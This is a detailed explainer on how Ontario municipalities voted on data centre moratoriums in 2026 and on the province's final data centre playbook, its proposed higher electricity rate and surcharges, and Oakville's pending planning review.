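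In their *Coordinated Response to Data Centre Infrastructure Capacity Growth Readiness* (2026), Ontario's Big City Mayors joined the province's regional chairs in asking the government to "consult urgently" with municipalities on the playbook's requirements. The 30-day comment period was awkward for councils, which usually need a staff report and a committee meeting before they take a position. Fabac told Hamilton councillors in August that staff would send their own comments by 12 September and seek council's endorsement afterwards. Council could still amend or add to the comments, but the province would receive those changes after the deadline.

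## How Hamilton, Mississauga and other municipalities voted, June to December 2026

Hamilton rejected a data centre pause that it had begun debating two months before Oakville passed its own. By early December, at least six Ontario municipalities had a pause in force, according to CP24's *Data centre moratorium coming to Toronto city council* (2026). Others had rejected one or ordered a study instead.

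### Hamilton, June and July

Slate Asset Management, a private investment firm, wants to turn about three square kilometres of Hamilton's harbourfront into a "digital and industrial" hub called Steelport. It asked the city to let it carve out about a quarter of that land, roughly 185 acres, for a possible data centre campus more than seven times the size of Hive's site in Oakville. In early June, hundreds of residents spoke against the request and a city committee refused it, according to CP24's *Hamilton advances proposed data centre moratorium in pushback to rapid AI buildout* (2026).

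The local campaign group Environment Hamilton says in *Next steps fighting AI data centres in Hamilton* that Slate confirmed the refusal had not stopped the project. Two councillors then proposed an interim control by-law.

Dozens of residents supported the idea at a planning committee meeting on 16 June, as did the vast majority of more than 200 written submissions. Residents worried about the electricity grid, utility bills, water pollution and constant noise, particularly in neighbourhoods that already have heavy industry. Some objected to AI itself because it threatens jobs and companies train it on artists' work without permission. An interim control by-law is a planning tool, so it could address the noise but not the use of artists' work.

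Anne Pasek, a Trent University researcher who studies the technology industry's effects on the climate, told the committee that data centres were unpopular partly because the industry had disclosed so little. She thought a city could use the pause to write its own standards for noise and water pollution. Slate urged the city to move quickly, arguing that the harbourfront already had electrical infrastructure from its industrial past and was close to universities and financial firms that need computing. A federally funded non-profit that provides computing to university researchers had expressed interest in using part of the campus.

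The committee sent the motion to council, which voted 15 to 1 on 24 June to advance it. Brad Clark, who had tried to exempt smaller data centres that support research, cast the only opposing vote, as Omstead (2026) reported in *Hamilton data centre pause survives first council vote, exemption rejected*.

Three weeks later, council met privately with its lawyers and then voted 10 to 6 against the pause. Sixteen members voted each time, so nine had changed sides. They had raised concerns about investment, litigation and research projects, according to Connect CRE's *Mississauga Putting Temporary Freeze On New Data Centres*. Mayor Andrea Horwath said the pause would "hold back Hamilton" and reduce opportunity for generations.

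Council could have dealt with the research concern in June by accepting the exemption Clark supported. Without it, the pause would have applied equally to a small university computing centre and a harbourfront data centre campus, which may have lost the proposal votes. The litigation concern is harder to assess because the lawyers gave their advice in private. In September, The Canadian Press reported that city staff were still studying possible rules on issues including energy demand and noise.

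### Burlington, Toronto and Waterloo Region

Before Oakville's August vote, Burlington's council also rejected a pause and ordered a policy review instead. The city had already received a site plan application for a 5,163-square-metre data centre. Connect CRE puts its power demand at about 20 MW, and the mayor puts it at 17 MW. Burlington's zoning already permits the use, so the review will probably affect later proposals more than this one. A pause could have stopped the project, because it probably did not have a building permit yet.

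Toronto's council faced two projects in late July. STACK Infrastructure, an American company, wanted to expand a data centre on Danforth Avenue in Scarborough, and Microsoft planned its facility in Etobicoke. Protesters outside city hall demanded a one-year moratorium on both, according to CP24's *Residents seek moratorium on Toronto data centres, as Mississauga approves pause* (2026). Parthi Kandavel, the councillor whose ward includes the Scarborough site, asked who would own the computers and whether Canadian institutions would have guaranteed access to them. More than 100 residents had come to a community meeting about the expansion, and one protester said the company did not attend.

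Council did not impose a pause. It told staff to review the city's planning policies and alert councillors to any large application, and it pressed the province for rules that would apply across Ontario. The review covers projects that existing zoning allows, which could go ahead without a council vote.

The city of Cambridge, in Waterloo Region, also looked to the province for rules. The region, like Halton, had no power to impose a freeze.

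### Mississauga's July vote and September by-law

Mississauga had a data centre proposal much further into the approval process than Oakville did. In August 2025, consultants for the American property firm Prologis applied to rezone land at Tenth Line West and Argentia Road for a two-storey data centre of about 220,000 square feet. City staff found the proposal generally consistent with provincial policy and the official plan. In April 2026, council sent the proposal back to staff to resolve outstanding issues, including engineering, stormwater and the building's layout.

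Prologis chose the site largely because it is next to transmission lines. The company put the project's peak demand at 40 MW and said it had no plans to expand. It also promised a closed-loop cooling system that would need 275,000 litres of water to fill and about 2,000 litres a day after that. Based on The Narwhal's upper estimate of water use per megawatt, an evaporative system for the same building could use up to 2.8 million litres a day. Prologis expected to create about 75 permanent jobs and pay more than $1.6 million a year in municipal property tax.

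These promises did not satisfy residents, who had asked for more detail at a town hall in June. Ashly Batista brought council a petition with more than 1,600 signatures calling for a city-wide pause. At the council meeting on 29 July, Councillor Sue McFadden asked whether the company had, since the town hall, contacted the people of Lisgar, the neighbourhood the project would affect. Alireza Harandi, the Prologis executive, said it had not.

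Another councillor, Alvin Tedjo, noted that the company's safeguards were voluntary and that no city rule would require it or a later operator to keep them, The Pointer reported. This is a good reason to write rules before approving a data centre, though a council can also hold a company to some promises through conditions on its approval.

Harandi proposed what he called a "practical middle ground". Council would ask staff to report by December on what an interim control by-law should cover and its likely effects. Meanwhile, the city would keep reviewing the Prologis application, and the company would hold off on filing an appeal, probably one over council's delay in deciding on the rezoning. The offer would have given the city a better-prepared by-law but left other developers free to seek permits until at least December.

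City staff had recommended a review without a pause. Their lawyer told council that nobody on staff disagreed with a pause, so staff seem to have objected mainly to imposing one before they had done the analysis. Council still voted unanimously for a motion by Martin Reid, the councillor for the area, to have staff draft the by-law. Reid had at first supported the Prologis project in principle. Mayor Carolyn Parrish did not vote. She said that council followed staff's advice "almost 99 percent of the time" and hoped that ignoring it this time would go well. She also blamed the provincial and federal governments for promoting data centres without giving cities any guidelines.

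The by-law came back to council on 16 September, weeks before the October municipal elections. Councillors running for re-election had suddenly taken firm positions in response to the public outcry, according to The Local's *The Data Centre Backlash Has Come to Mississauga* (2026). Council approved a one-year, city-wide ban on new data centres above 10 MW, which stopped the Prologis project.

Mississauga staff plan to bring final recommendations to council in spring or summer 2027, according to the city's *Data centre policy review*. The by-law expires on 16 September 2027, so if the recommendations were delayed by a few months, council would have to extend it or let the old rules return.

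### The appeals against Mississauga's by-law

Prologis appealed to the Ontario Land Tribunal, as it had threatened to do, and so did Montcrest, a Toronto asset manager (CityNews, *Mississauga data centre moratorium challenged by U.S. real estate giant, Toronto firm*, 2026). Prologis called the by-law "poorly conceived" and said that it was delaying investment. Reid replied that the city could "never put development before planning".

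Montcrest, which had played little part in the debate before, owns the Tahoe Centre, a property south of Toronto Pearson Airport. It cited the by-law's effect on the land's "potential future use", but did not answer questions about whether it planned a data centre there. An owner can therefore challenge a city-wide freeze without having announced a project.

Montcrest argues that the by-law regulates electricity use instead of land use, according to EconoTimes' *Ontario’s Ford Says Municipalities Should Choose Data Center Sites* (2026), which relays a Global News report. This argument would seriously threaten the by-law if the Tribunal accepted it, because section 38 covers only land use. But the by-law prohibits a type of building and uses the 10 MW limit only to define which buildings it covers. Oakville's 2009 by-law on gas plants also had a 10 MW limit, and the Tribunal's predecessor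 upheld that by-law. Montcrest could answer that a power plant's capacity is a feature of the plant itself, while a data centre's demand depends on the computers inside it.

The other expected argument is that the freeze is too broad. Mississauga may find this harder to answer because its staff warned about existing data centres. The 10 MW limit helps the city's case by exempting the smallest projects. The city can also point out that its zoning does not define data centres, which gives it a planning reason for a study.

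By 19 November the Tribunal had received both cases but had not set a schedule for deciding them. A ruling could easily come after the freeze's first year, as in Oakville's Glen Abbey case.

Premier Doug Ford dismissed the local freezes as "NIMBYism" in August but sounded more accommodating in November. He told reporters that if a municipality did not want a data centre, the developer should "move it to another municipality that does". This remark is not formal policy and does not bind the Tribunal. Ford also planned to meet Tedjo, by then mayor-elect, about the facilities proposed in Mississauga.

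### Votes from late August to December

Sault Ste. Marie's council voted at the end of August to have staff draft a by-law freezing approvals of large data centres until the city had a framework for evaluating them, according to CTV News' *Sault pauses approvals of AI data centres* (2026). Mississauga's council had also instructed staff to draft a by-law in July. Sault Ste. Marie's council planned to vote on its by-law on 21 September.

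Quinte West, a city east of Toronto, had two data centre proposals when its council considered pausing approvals. Council deferred a first motion in September after a heated debate (McGibbon, 2026, *Contentious notice of motion calling for temporary pause on data centre approval*). On 7 October it voted 8 to 5 against a pause of up to a year, with the mayor among the five in favour (Steele, 2026, *No pause on data centres in Quinte West*).

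All nine formal presentations that night were against the pause. Vincent Paquet, a co-founder of First Block, asked council to exempt his company's 18 MW project at a former paper mill. In return, he offered to legally commit to using no city water for cooling, meeting Ontario's noise limits at all times and imposing no costs on electricity customers. The company also wants to heat a greenhouse and a vertical farm with the centre's waste heat, but has not yet submitted those plans to the city.

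Greg Stanley of True North Sustainable Infrastructure, the company behind the other proposal, dismissed fears about water use as misinformation from the United States. He told council that a data centre using huge amounts of water "is not something that occurs" in Canada. This is wrong as a general claim, given the 40 litres a second that Microsoft may use in Etobicoke. His description of closed-loop cooling, which his company plans to use, was better supported.

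About two dozen residents spoke after the presentations, many of them worried about noise, water pollution, power use and infrastructure costs. The vote left both projects in the ordinary planning process, where the newly elected council would deal with them.

The election also changed the debate in Toronto, where Mayor Olivia Chow won re-election in October after promising a moratorium on AI data centres. Several councillors had campaigned on the same promise. Councillor Alejandra Bravo, an ally of Chow, will bring a motion to the council meeting of 9 and 10 December. Council can vote on it at that meeting only if two-thirds of members agree to debate it. Otherwise, it goes to a committee for more study.

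Bravo's draft would freeze data centres larger than 5,000 square metres in certain industrial areas and does not mention electricity. CP24 notes that this seems designed to avoid the objections to Mississauga's by-law. The 5,000-square-metre and 10 MW limits would cover similar data centres if those centres used as much power per square metre as the Prologis project, which would draw 40 MW in 20,439 square metres. At that density, a 10 MW centre would occupy about 5,100 square metres.

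Burlington's proposed centre, however, would use much more power for its size. At that power density, a building just under Toronto's limit could draw 16 to 19 MW, and denser designs could draw more. Toronto's rule may be easier to defend at the Tribunal, but it would be a less accurate measure of electricity and cooling needs. It also might not stop the STACK and Microsoft projects if they already have building permits.

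### Why the councils chose differently

The table includes Oakville and Ottawa for comparison.

| Municipality | Date in 2026 | Tool | Size limit | Project already proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | 15 July | Interim control by-law | None | Slate's harbourfront campus | Rejected 10–6; study continues |
| Burlington | Before 11 August | Policy review | None | Site plan application, 17–20 MW | No pause |
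| Toronto | Late July | Policy review | None | STACK and Microsoft projects | No pause |
| Oakville | 11 August | Interim control by-law | None | No application | In force, no appeal |
| Ottawa | August | Study; staff report large proposals | None | Requests to the local utility | No pause |
| Sault Ste. Marie | End of August | Order to draft a by-law | 50 MW | Unclear | By-law vote set for 21 September |
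| Mississauga | 16 September | Interim control by-law | 10 MW | Prologis rezoning application, 40 MW | In force, two appeals |
| Quinte West | 7 October | Interim control by-law | None | Two projects, one of 18 MW | Rejected 8–5 |
| Toronto | 9–10 December | Proposed moratorium | 5,000 square metres | STACK and Microsoft projects | Awaiting debate |

Most councils considering a specific project declined to freeze it. Hamilton, Burlington and Quinte West voted against a freeze, and in July Toronto chose a study instead. Mississauga, the clear exception, imposed a freeze, and the developer appealed, as it had promised. Oakville, which had no application before it, passed its by-law unanimously.

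A freeze is riskier for a council when a developer already has a project planned. The developer has spent money on plans and studies, so it has more reason to go to the Tribunal or a court, and council can see exactly which jobs and taxes it might lose. But eight votes in eight municipalities are too few to prove that this explains the results, and Hamilton's council knew about the Slate project when it voted 15 to 1 for the pause in June.

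The type of approval a project needed may also matter. Prologis was asking Mississauga for a rezoning, which council could have refused without a freeze, although the company could then have appealed. In Burlington, the zoning already allowed the data centre. The same was probably true of the paper mill in Quinte West, where First Block had applied for site plan approval. Apart from a pause, councils have little power over projects that the zoning already allows, so a pause would have made the most difference in the places that rejected one.

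Public pressure only partly explains how the councils voted. Residents filled the room in Hamilton, Mississauga and Quinte West, but only Mississauga's council approved a pause. The elections probably helped it pass there, but Quinte West's council voted against one in the same month as the election, at one of the best-attended meetings in the city's history.

A size limit could also make a freeze easier to support. Mississauga's size limit exempted small facilities. Hamilton's proposal had no size limit and failed partly because of concerns about small research centres. Oakville also set no size limit, but it had no research project waiting for approval.

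### The case against a pause and the replies

Mississauga's staff argued that a city can study data centres without stopping them, which is perhaps the best argument against a freeze. The ordinary process lets staff examine each project's noise, water and design without penalising a developer who followed the existing rules. A council can still keep an interim control by-law as an option, as Ottawa's has done.

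As in Oakville, a council can more safely wait for an application where a large project needs a rezoning than where the zoning already permits it. A council that waits may also face the threat of litigation that seems to have worried Hamilton's councillors.

Opponents also warn about lost investment. For Mississauga, a one-year delay to the Prologis project would postpone about $1.6 million in municipal property tax and 75 permanent jobs, which contradicts Batista's claim that residents "lose nothing from a one-year pause". The loss would be limited unless Prologis gave up on the site. Even then, another taxpaying business could use the land, and Prologis had already applied to put two industrial buildings on the neighbouring parcel.

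Horwath and Slate emphasised the larger risk, which is to a city's reputation with other investors, but neither estimated how much investment Hamilton would lose. Companies that have nothing to do with data centres have little reason to avoid a city over a one-year freeze on them. Data centre developers who need power by a certain date might go to places that want them, such as Greater Napanee in eastern Ontario, which changed its by-laws in February to permit data centres on industrial land.

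A data centre project that moves elsewhere in Ontario still uses the province's grid and produces emissions, so local freezes do little about either unless most municipalities adopt them. But the move spares the first town the noise and the loss of employment land, and may free up local electrical capacity. The Pointer reported that the Association of Municipalities of Ontario, which represents most of the province's municipalities, warned in its comments on Bill 40 that data centres could end up "blocking" other high-priority projects where capacity is short.

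Some critics would rather leave decisions about data centres to the province, which can compare projects and set the same standards everywhere. Toronto and Cambridge asked the province for common rules. However, the proposals with known sizes in Burlington, Quinte West and Mississauga range from 17 to 40 MW, below the province's 50 MW threshold, so each municipality would still have to decide whether its own rules were good enough.

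## The final playbook and the higher electricity rate, 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the Ontario government released the final playbook and an AI Industrial Strategy, a plan to expand the province's AI industry by 2031. It also announced legislation to charge data centres above 1 MW a higher electricity rate, with surcharges for the new power plants and transmission lines they need. The playbook's approval criteria apply only to large projects, but the higher rate would affect much smaller data centres too.

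### What the final playbook requires

*Ontario proposes higher electricity rates for AI data centres* (Freeman, 2026) reports that projects above 50 MW whose application began on or after 3 June 2025 must meet the playbook's criteria to connect to the grid. The energy ministry had suggested the 50 MW threshold in 2025, and the date matches the cut-off in Bill 40, the law behind the playbook.

A 50 MW threshold gives developers a reason to propose a 49 MW data centre, or to open with a 45 MW building and expand later. Bill 40 covers reconnections as well as new connections, so the province might be able to review an expansion that needs a larger connection. Counting all phases of a project on one site together would be simpler.

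The final playbook keeps the draft's three pillars of economic development, data sovereignty and community benefit. Developers must show that a project would help the local community and the economy and reduce pressure on water supplies (Casaletto, 2026, *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres*). The province will prioritize projects that keep Canadian data in the country and under Canadian law.

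The final playbook gives environmental performance more prominence. The draft listed it last under the community pillar, so a developer might have made up for high emissions by paying for a park. Pembina Institute's *Ontario data centre framework points Canadian policy in a constructive direction* describes environmental performance as a "key factor for approval" alongside economic, sovereignty and community considerations. David Pickup, the institute's director of electricity, welcomed the change but wanted more detail on how the province would assess environmental impacts and asked how it would help data centres run on clean power.

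Municipalities also have reason to want that detail. Carss (2026), in *New split for global adjustment costs explored*, points out that recent changes to provincial law stop them from requiring sustainable design features through site plan control. A town that cannot require efficient cooling at that stage has to rely more on its zoning and on the province's assessment.

The province also wants data centres to make "substantial investments" in their host communities but does not plan to give municipalities a veto, The Canadian Press reported in *Ontario to charge data centres higher electricity rates* (Barrie 360, 2026). Councils would keep their zoning powers, as in the draft, but would not get the right of refusal that the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives had wanted.

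A new online portal will guide developers through the application process. It could help the province compare projects that need the same electricity, which would be difficult if each application came through a different utility.

The strategy also sets a goal of "more than five new large AI data centres" by 2031, according to Canadian Shield Institute's *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy*. If five data centres each drew 320 MW, like Hive's planned facility, they would need 1,600 MW. That is 6.4% of Ontario's recent peak demand and less than a quarter of the roughly 7,000 MW that developers had requested by July. The goal has no upper limit, but it fits Premier Doug Ford's promise in August to pick only "a few".

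The Canadian Shield Institute, a policy group focused on Canada's economic independence, gave the whole AI strategy 4 out of 10 for sovereignty. It found that many of the commitments rest on intentions and existing programs, but credited the playbook with "concrete conditions" for data centre projects. It also warned that the strategy doesn't guarantee that "made-in-Canada" computing will come from Canadian companies, since a foreign firm's local subsidiary could supply it.

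### The bill and what is already in force

The legislation would let energy minister Stephen Lecce conditionally approve a data centre's connection or reconnection to the grid. Global News' *Ford government to introduce higher electricity rate, power surcharge* reports that the bill would also "codify" the playbook, or put it into law. News reports on 30 November described the legislation as planned or upcoming and gave no bill number. The government announced the legislation in a package that also aims to speed up mining development.

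With conditional approval, Lecce could accept a project that is not yet ready to connect. He might require the developer to finish a transmission line first, or to install the closed-loop cooling it had promised. Bill 40 already lets cabinet set such conditions by regulation, so the main change seems to be that the minister could set them for each project. This would be quicker but give one politician more control over which companies get electricity.

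Such conditions would partly address Green Party leader Mike Schreiner's complaint that little in the draft was enforceable, as long as the government checks whether developers have met them. They would not address Liberal member Ted Hsu's objection to the government's wide discretion, because the minister would make the final decision.

| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | What it still needs |
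|---|---|---|
| Cabinet's power to require approval for connections | In force since December 2025 under Bill 40 | Regulations that apply it to data centres |
| Playbook criteria for projects above 50 MW | Published as government policy | Legislation to codify them |
| Conditional approval by the minister | Proposed | Legislation |
| Intake portal | Announced | No new law |
| Higher rate for data centres above 1 MW | Proposed | Legislation and detailed billing rules |
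| Surcharges for new generation and transmission | Proposed | Legislation, amounts and a method of dividing costs |

In August, the Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines planned to create the rate by amending Ontario Regulation 429/04, which cabinet can do without a vote in the legislature. By November, the government had chosen legislation instead, possibly because a surcharge on one type of customer needs clearer legal authority. Opposition parties can therefore debate the rate, but they are unlikely to stop it because Ford's party has a majority.

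### How customers pay the global adjustment

The higher rate would change how data centres pay the global adjustment, a large part of the cost of electricity in Ontario. The rest is the market price.

Most power plants in Ontario have a contract or a regulated rate that guarantees them a certain income. If a plant is entitled to $90 per MWh and the market price is $40, the global adjustment covers the other $50, so the adjustment tends to rise when the market price falls. It also pays for conservation programs.

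Ontario divides the cost between two classes of customer. Class A consists of large users in the Industrial Conservation Initiative, such as factories, mines and many data centres. Their share depends on how much power they draw in the five hours of the year when demand across Ontario is highest:

Class A charge = total global adjustment × (customer's demand in the five peak hours ÷ Ontario's demand in those hours)

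The measuring year runs from 1 May to 30 April, and the result sets the customer's share for the following year. A factory that shuts down on a few very hot afternoons can therefore lower its bills for a whole year.

Class B includes most other customers, from small shops to offices, and pays for each kilowatt-hour. Its rate is whatever remains after Class A has paid, divided by all the energy Class B uses:

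Class B charge = (total global adjustment − Class A's payments) × (customer's energy ÷ all Class B energy)

Households pay it as well, usually as part of the regulated price on their bills.

The province charges Class A customers by peak demand because Ontario has to build enough power plants for its busiest hours. If large users draw less in those hours, the province eventually needs fewer plants. But in the short run the contracts still have to be paid, so other customers pay whatever one customer avoids.

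### The bill for a 100 MW data centre

A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW all year uses 876,000 MWh. Ontario's recent peak demand was about 25,000 MW. The other numbers in this example are round assumptions, not current IESO figures: a global adjustment of $8 billion a year, total electricity use of 140 million MWh a year, and Class B customers who use 100 million MWh of that and pay 80% of the global adjustment.

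| How the data centre pays | Share of the global adjustment | Annual charge | Charge per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, steady at 100 MW | 0.40% | $32 million | $37 |
| Class A, cut to 20 MW in the five peak hours | 0.08% | $6.4 million | $7 |
| Class B | 0.70% | $56 million | $64 |
| New class, if it costs more than Class B | More than 0.70% | More than $56 million | More than $64 |

The table leaves out the market price and the cost of delivering the power. The Class A percentages depend only on peak demand, so they would be the same whether the global adjustment came to $6 billion or $10 billion. The Class B percentage depends on how the classes split the cost. If Class B paid 70% instead of 80%, the data centre's share would be 0.61%, still well above its share in Class A.

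A data centre benefits from Class A even if it never cuts its demand. In this example, Ontario's average demand is about 16,000 MW, so a steady 100 MW load accounts for 0.63% of the energy the province uses. It accounts for only 0.40% of demand at the peak, when other customers use more. A customer whose demand rises on hot afternoons, such as an office, doesn't get this advantage.

The larger saving comes from cutting demand in the five peak hours. Cutting demand from 100 MW to 20 MW in those hours would reduce the data centre's grid use by 400 MWh, less than 0.05% of its annual use, and save it $25.6 million, or $64,000 per MWh. Nobody knows in advance which hours will be the five highest, so an operator would have to cut demand more often. Even with 100 hours of cuts, the saving would be about $3,200 per MWh, far more than the electricity itself costs.

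A data centre could switch to batteries or on-site generators to make those cuts without slowing its computers. An owner whose permits allowed it would have a strong reason to run backup diesel engines on hot, smoggy afternoons, when neighbours would least want the exhaust. Taking data centres out of the program would remove that incentive.

It would also remove an incentive to help the grid. Scott Rouse, managing partner of the energy consulting firm Energy@Work, told Carss that it was "reasonable to question" whether the program suits a data centre with a constant load. But he said a data centre with storage or its own generation could cut its demand in the five hours and get discounted power for the whole year, so he could see the rationale for a separate class. He suggested charging data centres a fair share of the global adjustment, along with higher prices when power is scarce. They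 would still save money by using less power during a shortage, but would not get a year-long discount for cutting demand for a few hours.

### The new rate class and existing data centres

The government calls the new category "Class C" and says it would have the highest industrial electricity rate in Ontario. Lecce went further, saying that data centres would pay more than families, small businesses and industries exposed to American tariffs, such as steel and auto manufacturing.

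News reports on the announcement don't give the rate in dollars. If Lecce's promise applies to the global adjustment, the rate would have to be higher than Class B's, because small businesses pay Class B rates. For the 100 MW data centre, that would be more than $56 million a year. If the government only meant that data centres would pay more than other large industrial users, the minimum could be lower, because many of those users pay Class A rates.

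How the government calculates the higher rate matters as much as the amount. The simplest option would be to add a percentage to the Class B rate. A 10% markup would bring the charge in the example to about $62 million. The government could instead charge for the largest amount of power a data centre may draw, which would encourage developers not to reserve more than they need. A third option would be to base the rate on the cost of new power plants.

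Andrew Pride, an engineer and energy management specialist, favours that last approach. He told Carss in August that new data centres should pay rates based on the cost of Ontario's next nuclear plants, without sharing the savings from past conservation work and older, cheaper power sources. Existing hydroelectric stations, for example, produce some of the province's cheapest power. If a new data centre pays the system's average cost, it gets a share of that cheap power while Ontario must build more expensive plants to serve it.

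In August, the ministry planned to apply the new class, Class C, only to new data centres. Existing ones could have stayed in Class A if they attested that they did not mine cryptocurrency. The law firm Miller Thomson told clients about that protection, and Harricks and Shyaka described Class C as a rate for new facilities.

The government's November plan also covers existing data centres above 1 MW. Freeman reports that the rate would apply "retroactively" to them, which probably means they would move to the new rate once it takes effect, not that they would owe money for past years. Kervin (2026) also reports in *Ontario proposes its highest power rate for data centres* that new and existing facilities would have to cover their full costs, although the Global News headline mentions only new ones.

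The change could be expensive for an existing 10 MW data centre in Class A. On the assumptions used above, it would pay $3.2 million a year in Class A if it ran steadily, or $640,000 if it cut 80% of its demand in the peak hours. At the Class B rate it would owe $5.6 million, and Class C should cost more. A company that bought batteries to earn the discount would lose much of the return on them. A company that rents space to other businesses would try to pass on the increase, but long contracts might prevent that.

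Moving the 100 to 200 MW of data centres already in the program to the Class B rate would bring in between $24 million and $99 million more a year, depending on their combined size and how much they now cut their power use at the peak. The upper figure is about 1.2% of the assumed $8 billion global adjustment, so households would notice little difference. A better reason than revenue to include existing data centres is to prevent an old facility from having a permanent price advantage over a new one doing the same work.

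The government could still exempt some of them. In August, the ministry asked which criteria should decide exemptions and mentioned customer type, ownership and how critical a service is. A hospital network could make a strong case. The province may also have an interest in the exemptions, because it plans to expand its own Guelph Data Centre. It has not said whether that facility would pay the new rate.

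Rouse wanted any exemption to be narrow, transparent and easy to verify. Otherwise, he said, people would argue over which data centres are "critical" instead of looking at their effect on the electricity system. Pride opposed judging some customers in a class more worthy than others, and said tax policy was a better tool for economic development.

Local utilities would also have to identify the data centres. A separate building full of servers is easy to recognise, but a bank's office tower might contain 1.5 MW of computers on the same meter as its lights and elevators. Charging the whole tower the higher rate would make the bank pay it for ordinary office use, while exempting the tower would let companies avoid the rate by putting their servers in larger buildings. A separate meter for the computers would solve most of the problem, but the owner would bear some cost.

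### Surcharges for new power plants and lines

A developer already pays for much of the equipment that connects its site to the grid. But the cost of a new power plant, or of a major line that serves a whole region, normally goes onto many customers' bills. The government wants to use surcharges to make data centre owners pay the share of that cost that their data centres cause.

To do that, it has to decide which costs data centres caused. This would be easy if Ontario built a line for only one campus. But in Halton, where other users account for most of the expected growth in demand, a data centre might bring forward a line that the region would have needed five years later anyway. Charging the data centre's owner for the whole line would be unfair, but charging nothing would leave other customers paying for it early.

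The cost of power plants is harder to divide because everyone on the grid uses them. The Pembina Institute cites modelling by the consulting firm Dunsky Climate + Energy Advisors, which found that a combination of renewable power and storage in Ontario would cost an average of $126 per MWh, and gas would cost $148 for about the same service. The institute advocates clean energy, so it has an interest in the comparison, but both figures are useful as rough estimates of what new supply costs.

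The 100 MW data centre would pay $104 per MWh for generation at the Class B rate, assuming a market price of $40 per MWh. New renewable supply would cost $22 per MWh more than that, and new gas supply $44 more. The difference would be $19 million to $39 million a year. If neither Class C nor a surcharge covered it, other customers would have to.

The surcharge could also lead more developers to build gas plants on their own sites if it made them pay the full cost of new grid supply. The Pembina Institute cites a global analysis that found 93% of energy supply deals for Canada's AI sector involve fossil fuels, a much higher share than in other countries. The playbook's environmental criteria could discourage on-site gas plants, but Ontario also gives priority to projects that generate their own power.

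### Whether other customers would bear no cost

Lecce said the rate was "designed to ensure that they pay the full cost of power", and that the province was "not allowing data centers to put costs on families". In August, the Government of Ontario had said that one sign of success would be that data centres did not affect people's electricity bills.

In the short term, other customers' bills might fall. Where Ontario has spare generating capacity, a new data centre would share the cost of plants that customers already pay for. The 100 MW facility would contribute more than $56 million a year to the global adjustment, which would slightly reduce other customers' share, and the market price it paid would cover most of the cost of its extra fuel.

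The result changes once Ontario has to build new plants, because they cost more than the system's average. The surcharge could solve this problem, but only if the government sets it high enough and updates it as construction costs change. Large nuclear projects often go over budget. If that happened after the province had fixed a data centre's surcharge before construction, the province would need a way to charge the data centre's owner again.

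The greater risk is that the expected demand never comes. Torys' *Bill 40, Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act* (2025) cites an IESO forecast that electricity demand would grow 75% over 25 years. Syed reports in *Ontario's big energy plans, explained* (2026) that Lecce is now planning for 90% growth by 2050. The government's plans include a nuclear station in Port Hope, east of Toronto, that it says would be the world's largest. Syed warns that ratepayers could pay for power the province does not need.

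The global adjustment would pass that cost on automatically. Suppose the province signed a 20-year contract at $126 per MWh to supply the 100 MW data centre, and the data centre closed after 10 years. If the power then sold for $40 per MWh on the market, the contract would cost $86 per MWh more than the sales brought in, or about $75 million a year. The province could not use Class C or a surcharge to collect that money from a customer that had left. The loss would be smaller if demand elsewhere had grown enough that Ontario needed the power anyway.

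Ontario's electricity customers have faced something similar before. They had to pay most of the cost of cancelling Oakville's gas plant, although they had chosen neither the plant nor its cancellation.

The province could protect customers by requiring a financial guarantee. In its 2025 consultation, the Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines asked about letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the developer does not. The province could also require a data centre to pay for a minimum amount of power for 15 or 20 years, even if it uses less. Those terms would make projects harder to finance, particularly for smaller companies. Without them, though, the promise that other customers will pay nothing depends on data centres staying open for as long as the power plants built for them.

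Data centres that generate their own power could leave other customers paying for most of their backup capacity. Suppose the 100 MW facility ran its own gas plant and used the grid only 5% of the time. At $64 per MWh, it would pay about $2.8 million a year in global adjustment, but Ontario would have to keep 100 MW available in case the gas plant failed on a hot afternoon. In this case, charging for the size of the connection would be fairer than charging for energy alone.

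Some costs might never appear on electricity bills, because Bill 40 allows public funding of transmission work. To show that data centres had covered the full cost, the government would have to publish what the centres paid in rates and surcharges, what Ontario spent on new supply and lines for them, and any public money used for that work.

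## Oakville's planning review and what could happen by August 2027

In its last update on the data centre study, on 16 October 2026, the Town of Oakville said staff were still reviewing its planning policies and regulations and no developer had applied to build a data centre. The moratorium ends on 11 August 2027, so at the start of December the town had a little over eight months left to decide what should follow it.

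### The study so far

The October update refers readers to a news release titled *Oakville moves forward with data centre planning review*. The town's data centre page lists no consultant, budget, terms of reference or completion date for the review. On that page, the town promises a public meeting if a developer applies, but does not announce one on possible new rules. By contrast, the 2016 motion to freeze development at Glen Abbey also named a lead consultant and set aside $300,000.

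The town describes the work as "key planning studies" on land use, infrastructure capacity, electricity, water, noise and environmental effects. Planners can study land use themselves, but they would probably need outside engineers for the noise and electrical work.

Mississauga has given its residents more detail than Oakville has, publishing a schedule with an interim report to council in fall 2026, public engagement in fall and winter, and recommendations in spring or summer 2027. The interim report will cover the study's scope, consultation strategy and timeline, according to a media advisory from the City of Mississauga (2026). Oakville's freeze ends 36 days before Mississauga's, so the town has less time for the same work.

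To vote on new zoning in early July 2027, Oakville's council would need to hold the public meeting by early June and give notice of it by mid-May. Staff would need draft rules by about the end of April. That leaves them five months from the start of December, including any time spent hiring consultants.

### The new council

A new council will act on the study that the previous one ordered. On 26 October, voters elected the new council and a new mayor, Jeff Knoll, to succeed Rob Burton. Turnout was 34%, according to the Town of Oakville's *The unofficial results are in for the 2026 Municipal Election* (2026). Tom Adams, who sponsored the moratorium, kept his seat unopposed. The new council was due to take office on 16 November and start training the next day, as the town announced in *Learn alongside Oakville’s incoming Council during orientation sessions* (2026).

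The election result gives little indication of how the new council will treat data centres. The August vote was unanimous, so any returning member who voted supported the freeze. Adams, its main advocate, also remains on council. But new members have no voting record on the subject, and council can repeal the by-law early by an ordinary vote.

### Lapse, extension or new rules

Council could let the freeze lapse if the study found the existing rules adequate. The freeze would also lapse if staff were late with the study and council did nothing. A developer could then get a building permit wherever the existing zoning allowed a data centre, and council could not freeze the same land again until August 2030. Council could still pass permanent zoning later, but the new rules would not stop a project that already had its permit.

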